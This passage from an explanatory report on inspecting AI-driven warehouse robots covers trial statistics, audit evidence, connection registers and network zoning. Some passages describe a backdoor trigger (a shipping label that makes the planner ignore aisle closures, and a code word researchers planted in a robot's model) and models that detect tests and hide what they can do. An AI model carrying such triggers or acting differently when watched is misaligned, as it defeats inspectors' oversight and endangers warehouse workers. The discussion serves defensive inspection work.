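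When the manufacturer supplies a fix, the inspector repeats the original attack and tries variations on it, because the fix may block one route and leave another open. The inspector also reruns the standard set of tests in case the fix has broken something else.

Finally, the report specifies which changes make its findings out of date. A full inspection after every update would be unaffordable for a robot that gets one each month, so the work should match the change. For the warehouse robot, a reasonable schedule would be:

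| Change | What the inspector repeats |
|---|---|
| New planning model, or new standing instructions for it | Planning trials and attack tests on the planner |
| New software on the robot or safety controller | All fixed tests |
| Different sensor, brake or safety setting | Braking and obstacle tests |
| New network link, support account or cloud supplier | Login, permission and connection tests |
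| New aisle layout, or people walking in new places | Whole-machine trials on the new layout |
| Published flaw in the same product | A test for that flaw |
| No known change for a year | Comparison with the frozen record, plus new attack testing |

The schedule works only if the operator learns about the changes, so the purchase contract has to oblige the manufacturer to announce them.

### What 300 clean trials show

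Some tests have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a support login can change the stopping distance, but testing the planner's behaviour requires statistics. Suppose warehouse staff mark an aisle as closed, and an inspector gives the robot a task and checks whether its plan enters that aisle. The inspector runs this test 300 times, under conditions drawn at random from normal work, and sees no failures.

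The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of one clean trial is 1 − p, so the chance of 300 independent clean trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 trials with no failures, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When no trials fail, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If one of the 300 trials had failed, the bound would have been about 1.6%.

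A bound of 1% is not very reassuring, because if the robot gets 200 such tasks a day, it could still enter a closed aisle twice a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the inspector would need about 30,000 clean trials, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. That is one more reason to have a separate safety controller.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the inspector uses 30 aisle layouts and runs each ten times. If the layout alone determines whether the planner fails, the repeats add no information. The inspector has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 9.5% instead of 1%.

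An adversary defeats the calculation altogether, because the bound describes an average over the conditions that the inspector sampled. Suppose one shipping label in 10,000 causes the planner to ignore aisle closures every time its camera sees that label. The chance that 300 random trials include such a label is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%,

so 97% of inspections would find nothing. Their bound would even be correct, since the average failure rate in normal work is only 0.01%. But an attacker who discovers the label can put it on every box, and the failure rate becomes 100%. The code word that computer scientists planted in a robot's AI model was a trigger of this kind. More random trials are an inefficient way to find such triggers. Attack testing is better because the tester searches for the bad conditions deliberately, but it gives no percentage at the end.

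The bound also no longer holds when the model changes, because the 300 trials tested only the old version. Rerunning them on the new version helps unless the manufacturer has seen the test cases and tuned the model to pass them. The inspector should therefore keep some cases secret from the manufacturer and share them only with the next inspection team.

A newer problem is that some models can detect when they are being tested. The latest Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, prioritises developing evaluations that still work when a model detects the test and may hide what it can do. The agenda covers advanced AI in general. For a warehouse robot, a cheap precaution is to run some trials in the real aisles during ordinary shifts and compare the results with the robot's working logs.

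### Objections to inspecting a machine that learns

An inspection is repeatable if a second team can reproduce the finding. The team doesn't need to reproduce every movement, since a language model can produce different plans for the same task. Suppose one team sees 6 failures in 300 trials (2.0%) and another sees 11 in 300 (3.7%). Chance alone would easily produce that gap, so the two inspections agree. If the second team had seen 40 failures, the teams would have to look for a difference in method or configuration. Variation means that a single demonstration proves little and inspection requires more trials, but statisticians have long had methods for studying variable processes.

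An inspection is harder to repeat on a cloud model because the supplier may replace or adjust the model without telling anyone, and the operator cannot compute the hash of a file it does not have. A contract can require a fixed version and notice of changes, but the operator still has to trust the supplier to comply. The operator can also run a small set of fixed tasks every day to check for changes. A daily run of 100 tasks has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one failure if the failure rate rises from zero to 5%, but only about a 39% chance if it rises to 0.5%.

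It is most useful to inspect the parts that should work whatever the model does. The inspector replaces the model with a program that sends the worst commands it can, such as full speed towards an obstacle. If the safety controller stops the robot every time, that result still holds after any change of model. This test covers collisions well but not bad plans such as the blocked fire exit.

Inspection also creates a security risk. The inspector holds passwords, design documents and a list of ways to attack the robot, and an inspection firm with twenty such clients is an attractive target. The operator can reduce the risk by supplying a spare robot on a separate network, with accounts that expire when the work ends. ISO/IEC 17020 requires inspection bodies to protect technical data against unauthorised access, tampering and loss, and to make legally enforceable commitments about the information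 they hold. Bengio and colleagues list secure access for independent third parties among their research priorities, which suggests the problem is unsolved for the most advanced models. Refusing inspection would leave the flaws in place for someone else to find, and for a warehouse robot, ordinary precautions are probably enough.

Protecting trade secrets, which manufacturers also often cite against publication, is a fair reason to withhold source code but a weak reason to withhold results. The operator can receive the full report under a confidentiality agreement, while the public gets the configuration, scope, level of access, number of findings in each grade and whether the fixes passed. A competitor could not learn how the robot works from any of that. The inspector may not need the source code anyway, since the university team that examined the Go2 apparently worked without Unitree's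 help. The operator has to negotiate publication before the inspection starts, because the standard makes confidentiality the default and a manufacturer with a bad result has little reason to waive it.

### Legal threats and the Newag trains

A manufacturer may sue an inspector it did not invite. The clearest recent example is the dispute over the Polish manufacturer Newag's Impuls passenger trains, which concerns ordinary control software rather than AI. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), hired the security research group Dragon Sector to find out why some trains would not start. According to RollingStock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, the researchers said they had found undocumented code that locked a train when it was in an independent repair shop or had travelled a million kilometres. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For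 Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* adds that the code used the train's GPS position and could react to replacement parts without approved serial numbers.

Newag denies causing any faults. In its own account of the affair, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), the company calls the accusation an absurdity and a lie, and argues that it had no motive because maintenance is only about 5% of its business.

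Dragon Sector was not fully independent by the test of who selects and pays the inspector, because its client competes with Newag for repair work. That makes the technical evidence more important. Olszewski (2025), a state secretary in Poland's digital affairs ministry, told parliament that the national incident response team, CSIRT NASK, judged the group's reports credible, factual and consistent with accepted practice in digital forensics and software analysis. Olszewski does not say that the team repeated the work on a train, so its opinion supports the method but is not a reproduction.

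Newag sued both SPS and individual members of Dragon Sector. Techdirt reports two cases in separate courts, one seeking $1.7 million for copyright violations and unfair competition and the other $1.36 million. Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the copyright trial opened on 28 August 2024 and that Newag acknowledged the researchers had not modified the trains' software. Dragon Sector had already said so in a statement quoted by Railway Technology. Whether the researchers modified the software matters for safety as well as copyright, because the trains carried passengers.

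In March 2024, Poland's anti-corruption bureau began auditing a regional contract for 17 Newag trains, according to CBA's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*. On 12 May 2025, the Polish infrastructure ministry told parliament that the regional prosecutor in Kraków was still investigating the locks, and it declined to take a position until the investigation ended (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The outcomes of the investigation and of Newag's lawsuits remain unconfirmed in late 2026.

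Whatever the courts decide, the researchers have had to defend themselves for work that the response team considered sound. The workshop's invitation did not prevent the lawsuits, because Newag claims the copyright in the software and had not agreed to the analysis. The warehouse operator can avoid this by negotiating before it buys the robot, when the manufacturer still wants the sale. The contract should let inspectors chosen by the operator copy and analyse the software, and the manufacturer should promise not to sue over work within the agreed scope. That promise would not protect a researcher who buys the same robot second-hand.

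## Does independent inspection change how firms behave?

Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of independent inspection on robots, or measured whether security approval makes vehicles harder to attack. The strongest evidence comes from other regulated fields, mainly a randomised experiment in India that compared two ways of hiring pollution auditors, and several studies in the United States that compared workplaces that had safety inspections with workplaces that did not.

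### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which measures their air and water pollution. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

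Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test alternative rules. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to these rules for two years.

| | Existing rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
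| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the existing rules, without telling the auditors. The colleges found 59% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, while the auditors had reported 7%. Across all pollutants, auditors under the existing rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

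Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the main problem was how plants hired auditors, and expelling a few dishonest firms would not have solved it.

The plants also polluted less, although this result is weaker. About six months after the last audit, pollution readings at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings). Water pollution accounted for most of the fall. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

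The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, probably because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the regulator found a plant at more than ten times the pollution limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when a plant was over the limit but by a factor of less than 1.5.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, auditors who received higher fees without any checks could have kept the money and continued to invent numbers.

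### Workplace safety inspections

Both groups in the Gujarat experiment had auditors, so it doesn't show whether inspection is better than no inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian firms that government inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar firms that they had not inspected. All were in high-injury industries. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The study found no damage to employment, payroll, sales, credit ratings or survival, though a sample of this size cannot rule out small losses.

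The study is less random than its title suggests. The researchers did not have the list from which the inspectors drew firms, so they built their own comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. For that reason, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, classifies the design as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible.

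The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery to choose workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary from the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3%, or by 4% at the workplaces inspectors visited. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The estimate probably understates the effect, because within three years inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces the lottery had not chosen.

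Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate a larger effect for the federal programme, with 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer per inspection. The estimate from the same lottery is thus either 4% or 9%, depending on the period and method. The benefit is probably real but modest. Johnson, Levine and Toffel also calculate that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where a visit would help most. For robots, that might mean first inspecting those that share aisles with people.

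The newest pooled estimate is larger. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined studies from Europe and North America and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 3% to 43%). Many of those studies are observational, and inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces first, where injuries may fall after a bad year even without an inspection, so the American lottery is a better guide to the size of the effect.

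Some trials have found no benefit. Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, randomly assigned the home-care services of 96 Norwegian municipalities to inspections, workshops or neither. Neither measure had a significant effect on workers' health or sick leave. The trial is weak evidence that inspections do nothing, because fewer than half of the workers answered the first survey and the pandemic began partway through. The inspectors may also have missed the main hazards, since they gave three weeks' notice, used a standard checklist and visited only the services' offices, while the lifting and other heavy work took place in patients' homes.

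Inspection can also improve machines without preventing accidents. One experiment randomly assigned 204,000 cars to yearly inspection, a single inspection in three years or none. The inspected cars were in better technical condition, but over four years the three groups had similar accident rates.

### Cybersecurity audits

US power companies have had to meet mandatory cybersecurity standards since 2008. Regional oversight bodies audit them, so unlike the Gujarat plants, the companies can't choose a lenient auditor. For *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, Sahin, Sahin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who had implemented, audited, drafted or advised on these standards. All of them valued the standards as a minimum level of security.

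The interviewees were less positive about the audits. Sixteen said some companies take staff away from operations and maintenance to gather evidence, and one recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours on it, roughly a year's work for one person. Nine described mock audits in which staff rehearse their answers. Sixteen said some auditors know office computing but not industrial equipment. One said the password rules did not allow the long, simple passphrases that security specialists now prefer.

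Most of the interviewees had worked on compliance for power companies, so they had reasons to dislike audits. Interviews also can't show whether break-ins became rarer. But their complaints do show that independence isn't enough. An auditor with no stake in the result can honestly confirm that a company has the right documents, even if those documents are weak evidence of how hard the company is to attack.

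*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 field studies of security measures, found that reducing what attackers can reach and installing security updates quickly were the best predictors of fewer incidents. Results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were inconsistent. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%, but it ranked last of eleven measures in an insurance broker's study of whole organisations. This may be because some organisations report using it when they have protected most of their accounts but not all.

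The review concludes that laws requiring specific measures are unlikely to reduce risk, because how well an organisation carries out a measure matters more than whether it has one. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Most of the studies are correlational, and if organisations apply a measure badly, the answer may be to test it better rather than to stop requiring it. For the warehouse robot, the inspector should try to log in to every support account without the second proof of identity, instead of asking the manufacturer whether it uses one.

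### From factories to robots

Inspection makes the warehouse robot safer only if an inspector finds a flaw and reports it honestly, someone gets it fixed, and the fix makes a successful attack less likely. The evidence supports some of these steps much better than others.

Honest reporting transfers best, because an inspector hired by the robot's manufacturer has the same conflict of interest as an auditor in Gujarat. The Gujarat results support assigning inspectors and fixing their fees in advance. They also suggest that the fee should cover the real cost of the work and that a second team should repeat a random fifth of the tests. Even that share of checks is hard to escape. If an inspector invents ten results, the chance that the second team repeats at least one of them is

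1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

These repeats suit fixed tests better than open-ended attack testing, in which two careful teams can find different flaws. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that could help. The person paying for the inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For example, the operator could put a default password on an isolated spare robot. An inspector who misses it probably skipped that test.

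Whether a firm fixes the flaws an inspection finds depends on the consequences of leaving them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat faced closure, while a warehouse robot's manufacturer may face only an unhappy customer. The operator can put some pressure on the manufacturer by withholding part of the price until the fix passes a second test. An insurer could raise its premium, but there is little evidence on how well insurers' inspections work. Schubert and colleagues asked for reports on inspections by accident insurers but received none, for data protection reasons.

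The weakest step in the case for inspection is the claim that the fixes prevent attacks. Removing a pollutant from a plant's wastewater reduces how much reaches the river, but if a manufacturer closes one route into a robot, an attacker can look for another. A firm can therefore satisfy every item on a checklist and remain almost as easy to attack. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* describes an analysis of a British government scheme whose basic controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the relevant flaws in a random sample. But attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws and don't choose them at random, so the 1.5% that the controls missed may include the ones they want.

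### A trial for robots

The obvious trial would inspect some warehouses and not others, then count the break-ins. Suppose that each year intruders take control of a robot at 1% of uninspected warehouses, and inspection lowers this to 0.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of warehouses needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

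where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. That comes to roughly 4,700 warehouses per group for one year. If inspection reduced break-ins by only 9%, like the injuries in California, each group would need about 183,000. The count could also mislead, because inspected firms may get better at noticing break-ins and so report more of them.

A more practical trial would measure how easily a skilled team can break in. It would divide warehouses into three groups: one with no inspection, one with inspectors chosen and paid by the manufacturer, and one with assigned inspectors, fixed fees and repeat tests. All the firms would consent in advance to an attack test at an unannounced time about six months later. If the team could take control of a robot at 60% of uninspected warehouses and 40% of inspected ones, 95 warehouses per group would be enough to detect the difference. The attack team should not see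 the inspectors' checklist, because firms could then do well by fixing only what was on it.

Such a trial would work for things each warehouse controls, such as passwords, support accounts and safety settings. Flaws in the product are harder to study. If an inspector finds one and the manufacturer sends the fix to every robot, the uninspected warehouses become safer too, and the trial would underestimate the benefit. The researchers would have to randomise by robot model instead, perhaps by inspecting models in random order and comparing those already inspected with those still waiting. With only twenty or so models, they could detect only a very large effect.

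## How can every network connection be documented and checked?

A connection register copied from the manufacturer's manual lists only the connections the manufacturer chose to mention, so the operator needs a complete list and a way to check it against the machine.

### What the register holds

Government agencies have published detailed, voluntary advice on documenting industrial equipment and its network connections. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025) describes an asset inventory, or list of devices, with 14 high-priority fields, including each device's communication protocols, open ports and user accounts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concentrates more on the links between devices. Its *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* (2025) recommends an approved business case for every link and a regular review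 of whether the link is still necessary. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026) also recommends making a senior person accountable for the risk and considering what would happen if the link failed.

For a machine that moves, the register should record nine things about each link: both endpoints, protocol, direction, purpose, data carried, authentication, owner, approval date, and the effect of cutting the link. An asset inventory alone would be a poor substitute. CISA gives a device's owner medium priority, and whether it communicates by cable, cellular network or satellite only low priority. That ranking may suit a water company with thousands of devices to list, but an unexpected cellular modem gives a warehouse robot a way around the warehouse's firewall.

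People most often forget links that don't use the main network. NCSC warns about 4G modems that suppliers build into equipment for their own access, Bluetooth or Wi-Fi that remains on after setup, and USB sticks that carry settings. Update channels and maintenance ports also belong in the register, even if a technician plugs in a laptop only twice a year.

CISA's December 2025 guidance notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need internet access, and that vendors may not disclose which functions connect to outside networks. It advises buyers to find out where the vendor hosts its models, and whether the product can run on the premises or without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

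### A register for the warehouse robot

The table shows the links that leave the warehouse robot. A full register would also cover the links between its own computers.

| Link | Endpoints and direction | Protocol and authentication | Purpose and data | Owner and approval date | If someone cuts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner | Robot opens a link to the model supplier's cloud; data flows both ways | Encrypted web link; certificate for each robot | Sends camera images and tasks, receives plans | Automation manager, 2 March 2026 | Robot finishes its current move and parks |
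| 2. Orders | Robot opens a link to the warehouse order system; data flows both ways | Encrypted messages; certificate for each robot | Receives orders, reports progress | Warehouse systems manager, 2 March 2026 | Robot gets no new jobs |
| 3. Updates | Robot opens a link to the manufacturer's server; files flow in | Encrypted web link; manufacturer's digital signature on each file | Fetches new software | Maintenance manager, 9 March 2026 | Robot keeps its old software, including any flaws |
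| 4. Remote support | Manufacturer connects through a warehouse gateway; data flows both ways | Encrypted tunnel; personal login with a second proof of identity | Reads fault logs, changes settings | Maintenance manager, 9 March 2026 | A technician has to visit |
| 5. Stop button | Button to safety controller, one way | Dedicated radio; code shared by one button and one robot | Sends a constant "all clear" signal, which ends when someone presses the button | Floor safety manager, 2 March 2026 | Robot stops |
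| 6. Maintenance port | Technician's laptop to motion controller by cable; data flows both ways | Manufacturer's protocol; password | Calibrates the wheels | Maintenance manager, 9 March 2026 | No effect on normal work |

The record of a connection's direction should state both which end opens it and which end sends the important data, because they may differ. For example, the robot opens the link to the planner, but the planner sends back the plans that move the robot.

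The last column matters in two situations. If the manufacturer reports a break-in at its support centre, the maintenance manager can see that closing link 4 will only mean a technician has to visit. The robot also has to respond safely when it loses a wireless link, since anyone with a radio jammer can cut one. The stop button in the table sends a constant signal, so the robot stops if the signal is jammed. If the button sent a signal only when someone pressed it, jamming would disable it without anybody noticing.

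The register is also useful to an intruder. NCSC calls records like this a high-value target and points out that stolen information about industrial equipment stays valuable for years because the equipment is in service for so long. The operator should limit who can read the register and keep a history of every change.

### Zones and conduits

A list of links does not restrict anything by itself. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control system security, provides a way to turn the list into rules using zones and conduits. CISA describes a zone as a group of equipment that needs the same level of protection, and a conduit as a controlled path between zones that lets only authorised traffic pass.

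The operator starts with consequences, asking what harm could follow if someone took over each device. It then puts devices with similar answers in the same zone, works out which zones have to communicate, and blocks everything else. The warehouse might have five zones:

- **Safety:** the safety controller, lidar and stop button.
- **Motion:** the motion controller, main computer and cameras.
- **Warehouse systems:** the order system and staff screens.
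- **Gateway:** a buffer that handles all traffic to and from the internet.
- **Office:** email, payroll and similar computers.

Suppose these zones contain 50 devices. On a flat network, where any device can contact any other, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of devices to check. Five zones make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and the warehouse needs four of them: safety with motion, motion with warehouse systems, motion with the gateway, and office with warehouse systems. An infected payroll computer then can't directly reach a robot's wheels. Devices inside one zone can still reach each other, so NCSC recommends finer divisions where possible, for example by letting a sensor communicate only with its own controller.

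The safety zone should have the fewest conduits, because the intruders at the petrochemical plant in 2017 reached the safety controllers over the network. On the warehouse robot, the conduit from safety to motion can be one-way. The safety controller can then report that it has stopped the robot, but nobody can change the 1 m stopping distance from the motion side. An engineer has to walk up to the robot to change it.

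Zoning fails when something bypasses the conduits or misuses a permitted one. A technician who plugs an infected laptop into the maintenance port brings the infection into the motion zone. A dangerous plan from the cloud model arrives by an approved path, so the firewall lets it through. Under the principle of least privilege, each link should allow only what its function requires.

### Pushing data out

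Many AI services only need to read data. A program that predicts when a motor will fail, for instance, needs temperature and vibration readings but not control of the motor. For such uses, CISA's December 2025 guidance encourages designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. The robot sends a copy of its readings to a server in the gateway zone, where the AI vendor collects them. An attacker who breaks into the vendor's systems can steal the readings or falsify the predictions, but has no standing connection to the robot.

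NCSC goes further and recommends that equipment inside the OT network start every connection, so that the network accepts none from outside. A support technician connects to a broker, an intermediary computer in the gateway zone, which passes the session on to the robot and can record or end it.

"Outbound-only" can be misleading because a connection that the robot opens may still bring commands back, as the planner link does. An operator can make data flow physically one-way by installing a data diode, a hardware device that transmits in only one direction. A diode would suit the motor readings, but it would make the planner useless because no plans could return. Installing a second diode for the return traffic doesn't solve this, and NCSC advises against the usual version of that design, in which software on the protected side has to handle the untrusted data.

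The planner therefore needs a two-way link, and the operator has to control what comes back. NCSC recommends checking messages at the boundary against a fixed format and accepting only those that fit. The gateway could accept a plan of shelf numbers and a few named actions, and reject any message that also included a change to the speed limit. The operator can still move everything else, such as battery histories and fault logs, to one-way links.

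### Comparing declared and observed links

Let D be the set of links declared in the register, and O the set an inspector observes. Suppose an inspector examines the warehouse robot for two weeks and finds seven links. Five are in the register. The other two are a Bluetooth radio that still accepts setup requests (7) and a cellular modem (8). The inspector sees no sign of remote support (4).

D = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}

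O = {1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8}

O − D = {7, 8}, the undocumented links

D − O = {4}, the stale or dormant link

A stale link no longer exists or is no longer needed, while a dormant link still works but carried no traffic during the check. Deleting a dormant link from the register would leave a working connection that nobody monitors. The inspector should therefore ask the manufacturer when it last used remote support. If a technician fixed a fault remotely during those two weeks, the session must have used another route, probably the modem. The register would then describe the safe route through the gateway, while the manufacturer used one that bypasses the gateway.

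NCSC advises operators to investigate each mismatch, find out whether someone planned the change, and document it if so. The maintenance manager might simply switch off the Bluetooth radio. Someone with the authority to refuse the modem needs to decide whether to allow it.

Comparing the declared links (D) with the observed links (O) works only if a person approves each declared link for a reason. If the register were filled in automatically from network traffic, D and O would always match, and an intruder's link would be registered along with the others.

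### How inspectors observe links

No single method would have found all seven links. The cheapest is traffic capture, in which the inspector copies the data passing through the warehouse network and notes which devices communicate, when and how much. This reveals links 1 to 3 but not the cellular modem, the Bluetooth radio or the stop button, because their signals never cross that network. It can also miss rarely used links. If the robot contacts a server for a few minutes every 30 days, a seven-day capture starting on a random day has only about a 7/30 = 23% chance of including the contact. A link that activates only on an outside signal may never appear.

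Inspectors can get some quiet devices to respond by sending them test messages, but the NCSC warns that such active scanning can freeze or crash old industrial equipment. It advises operators to use methods that the manufacturer has tested, preferably during planned maintenance. Before scanning a warehouse robot, operators should park it with its wheels off the floor so that it can't drive away if the scan causes a malfunction.

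An internet scan shows which systems outsiders can reach. *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks* (Casey, 2026) reports that a Dutch team found these systems accessible online. But such a scan would miss the warehouse robot's planner link, because the robot opens that link itself and accepts no incoming connections.

A radio scan finds wireless links by listening for transmissions. In a working warehouse, the inspector would also pick up phones, scanners and the other robots, so a shielded room is a better place for the test. Oslo's transport operator tested its buses inside a mountain for similar reasons. The scan would find the Bluetooth radio, and the modem if it transmits, but not a receiver that doesn't transmit.

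An inspector can find hardware that has never transmitted, such as a modem, by taking the robot apart and identifying every circuit board, antenna and socket. But many chips combine several functions. A Wi-Fi chip may also contain a Bluetooth radio, and the hardware alone doesn't show whether any software uses it. The findings also apply only to the robot that was taken apart.

Finally, the inspector can cut the links one at a time, with the robot in a closed area, and watch what happens. This also tests the last column of the register. If the robot still receives plans after the planner link is cut, it must have another route. Cutting single links can miss a backup link that opens only when two others fail. The six links make 15 pairs, so testing every pair is slow but feasible.

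An undeclared use of a declared, encrypted link is harder to detect than any of these. The capture shows that the robot sent data to the planner's address, but not what the data was. An unusual volume of data can be a clue, but a small transfer is easy to miss. A status report the size of the Unitree G1's, 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes, adds up to about 1.3 megabytes a day, too little to notice among camera images.

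With the manufacturer's help, an inspector can record the data before the robot encrypts it. Mayoral-Vilches did this on the G1 without that help. A permanent device that decrypts the traffic would also work, but NCSC points out that anyone who compromised it could read or alter everything passing through. A temporary recording on a spare robot is safer. Neither method shows what the model supplier does with the images it receives, so the operator depends on contract terms and access to the supplier's records for that information.

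### Unexplained devices in power inverters

The best-known allegation of undocumented links concerns solar inverters, which convert power from solar panels into a form that homes and the grid can use. Most are made in China, and manufacturers build in remote access for updates and maintenance. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US officials were reassessing the risk from these inverters after unexplained communication equipment was found inside some Chinese-made units. One source said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers had also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios. Such equipment could let an outsider bypass electricity companies' firewalls.

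The public evidence was limited. Reuters had two unnamed sources, who did not name the manufacturers, and it could not determine how many inverters had been examined. pv magazine India (2025) said it could not verify the story. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025).

According to PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025), the head of the US solar trade association called the claims serious and said they were another reason to keep tax credits for domestic production. The European Solar Manufacturing Council asked for rigorous audits and a full list of the software in each product. Audits may still be a good idea even though both groups were also arguing for policies that could help their members compete with Chinese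 companies.

The US Department of Energy then examined about 30 inverters. Its report, dated 20 January 2026, was not public, but Groom (2026) described it for Reuters. Two inverters differed from their official documentation, and the department judged both differences "non-malicious and non-intentional". It found no definitive evidence that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions.

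pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) gives a likely reason for such mismatches. Documentation often lists only the communication features that the manufacturer has switched on, so a product may contain a radio that its papers omit. The department advised owners to check which features their inverters have and disable those they don't need. A connection register should likewise list the radios that are present but switched off, because a software update could switch them on.

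These results make the original allegation less credible but do not disprove it. The department did not publish how it chose the 30 inverters. Even if it picked them at random and its tests never missed a malicious device, up to about 9.5% of inverters could still contain one, at 95% confidence. A separate discovery of suspicious components in Denmark is weaker support for the allegation than it first seemed, because a Danish trade group said the equipment had nothing to do with solar power. The German broadcaster DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

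Guyot (2026) reports in *Sans mot de passe ni alerte* that a flaw in iSolarCloud, the online service of the Chinese manufacturer Sungrow, may have exposed 470,000 European solar installations to remote commands before Sungrow fixed it. Owners already knew about the link to this service, and a search for hidden radios would not have found the flaw. An operator with a limited budget should probably test declared cloud links first, then look for undeclared ones.

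### What a software bill of materials adds

The European manufacturers asked for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's software components with their versions and suppliers. A hardware bill of materials does the same for physical parts. NCSC suggests asking for both before buying, and in its December 2025 guidance CISA tells operators to require an SBOM from vendors that build AI into industrial products.

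When somebody publishes a flaw in a Bluetooth component, for example, the operator can search the SBOM and learn within minutes whether the warehouse robot contains the affected version. The SBOM can also expose gaps in the register. If the SBOM lists a remote-access program or video-streaming software that no declared link uses, the inspector knows what to ask about. Similarly, a modem in the hardware list would have revealed link 8 without a teardown.

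A component list doesn't show whether the robot uses a component or where it connects, and a supplier can leave out anything it wants to hide. An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) may also contain little information about the AI itself. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, has a separate principle on documenting data, models and prompts. A list of the software on a solar inverter also would not cover a flaw in the manufacturer's cloud service.

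An SBOM also goes out of date with the next update. The purchase contract should require a new one with every release, and the inspector should compare it with the files on the robot.

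## Who is responsible for each sensor?

A connection register shows where a sensor's data goes, but not whether the readings are accurate or who can take a faulty sensor out of use. Those questions fall to the sensor's owner, but "owner" can mean four different things:

- the company with legal title to the hardware
- whoever controls the data
- whoever has to keep the readings accurate
- whoever has the authority to disable the sensor

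Responsibility for the warehouse robot's lidar could be split among four parties. If the operator leased the robot, a finance company would own it. The manufacturer might store the data on its own server, a contractor might calibrate the lidar, and the shift supervisor might be the only person with the authority to take the robot out of service.

A security requirement should give one named role both the duty to keep a sensor accurate and the authority to disable it. If these are split, a contractor who notices that the lidar is drifting has to persuade a supervisor, who may be behind on orders, to stop the robot. The supervisor won't know when to stop it without seeing the calibration results. Making the legal owner responsible solves neither problem, because the owner may be a finance company that is unlikely to know the lidar is dirty.

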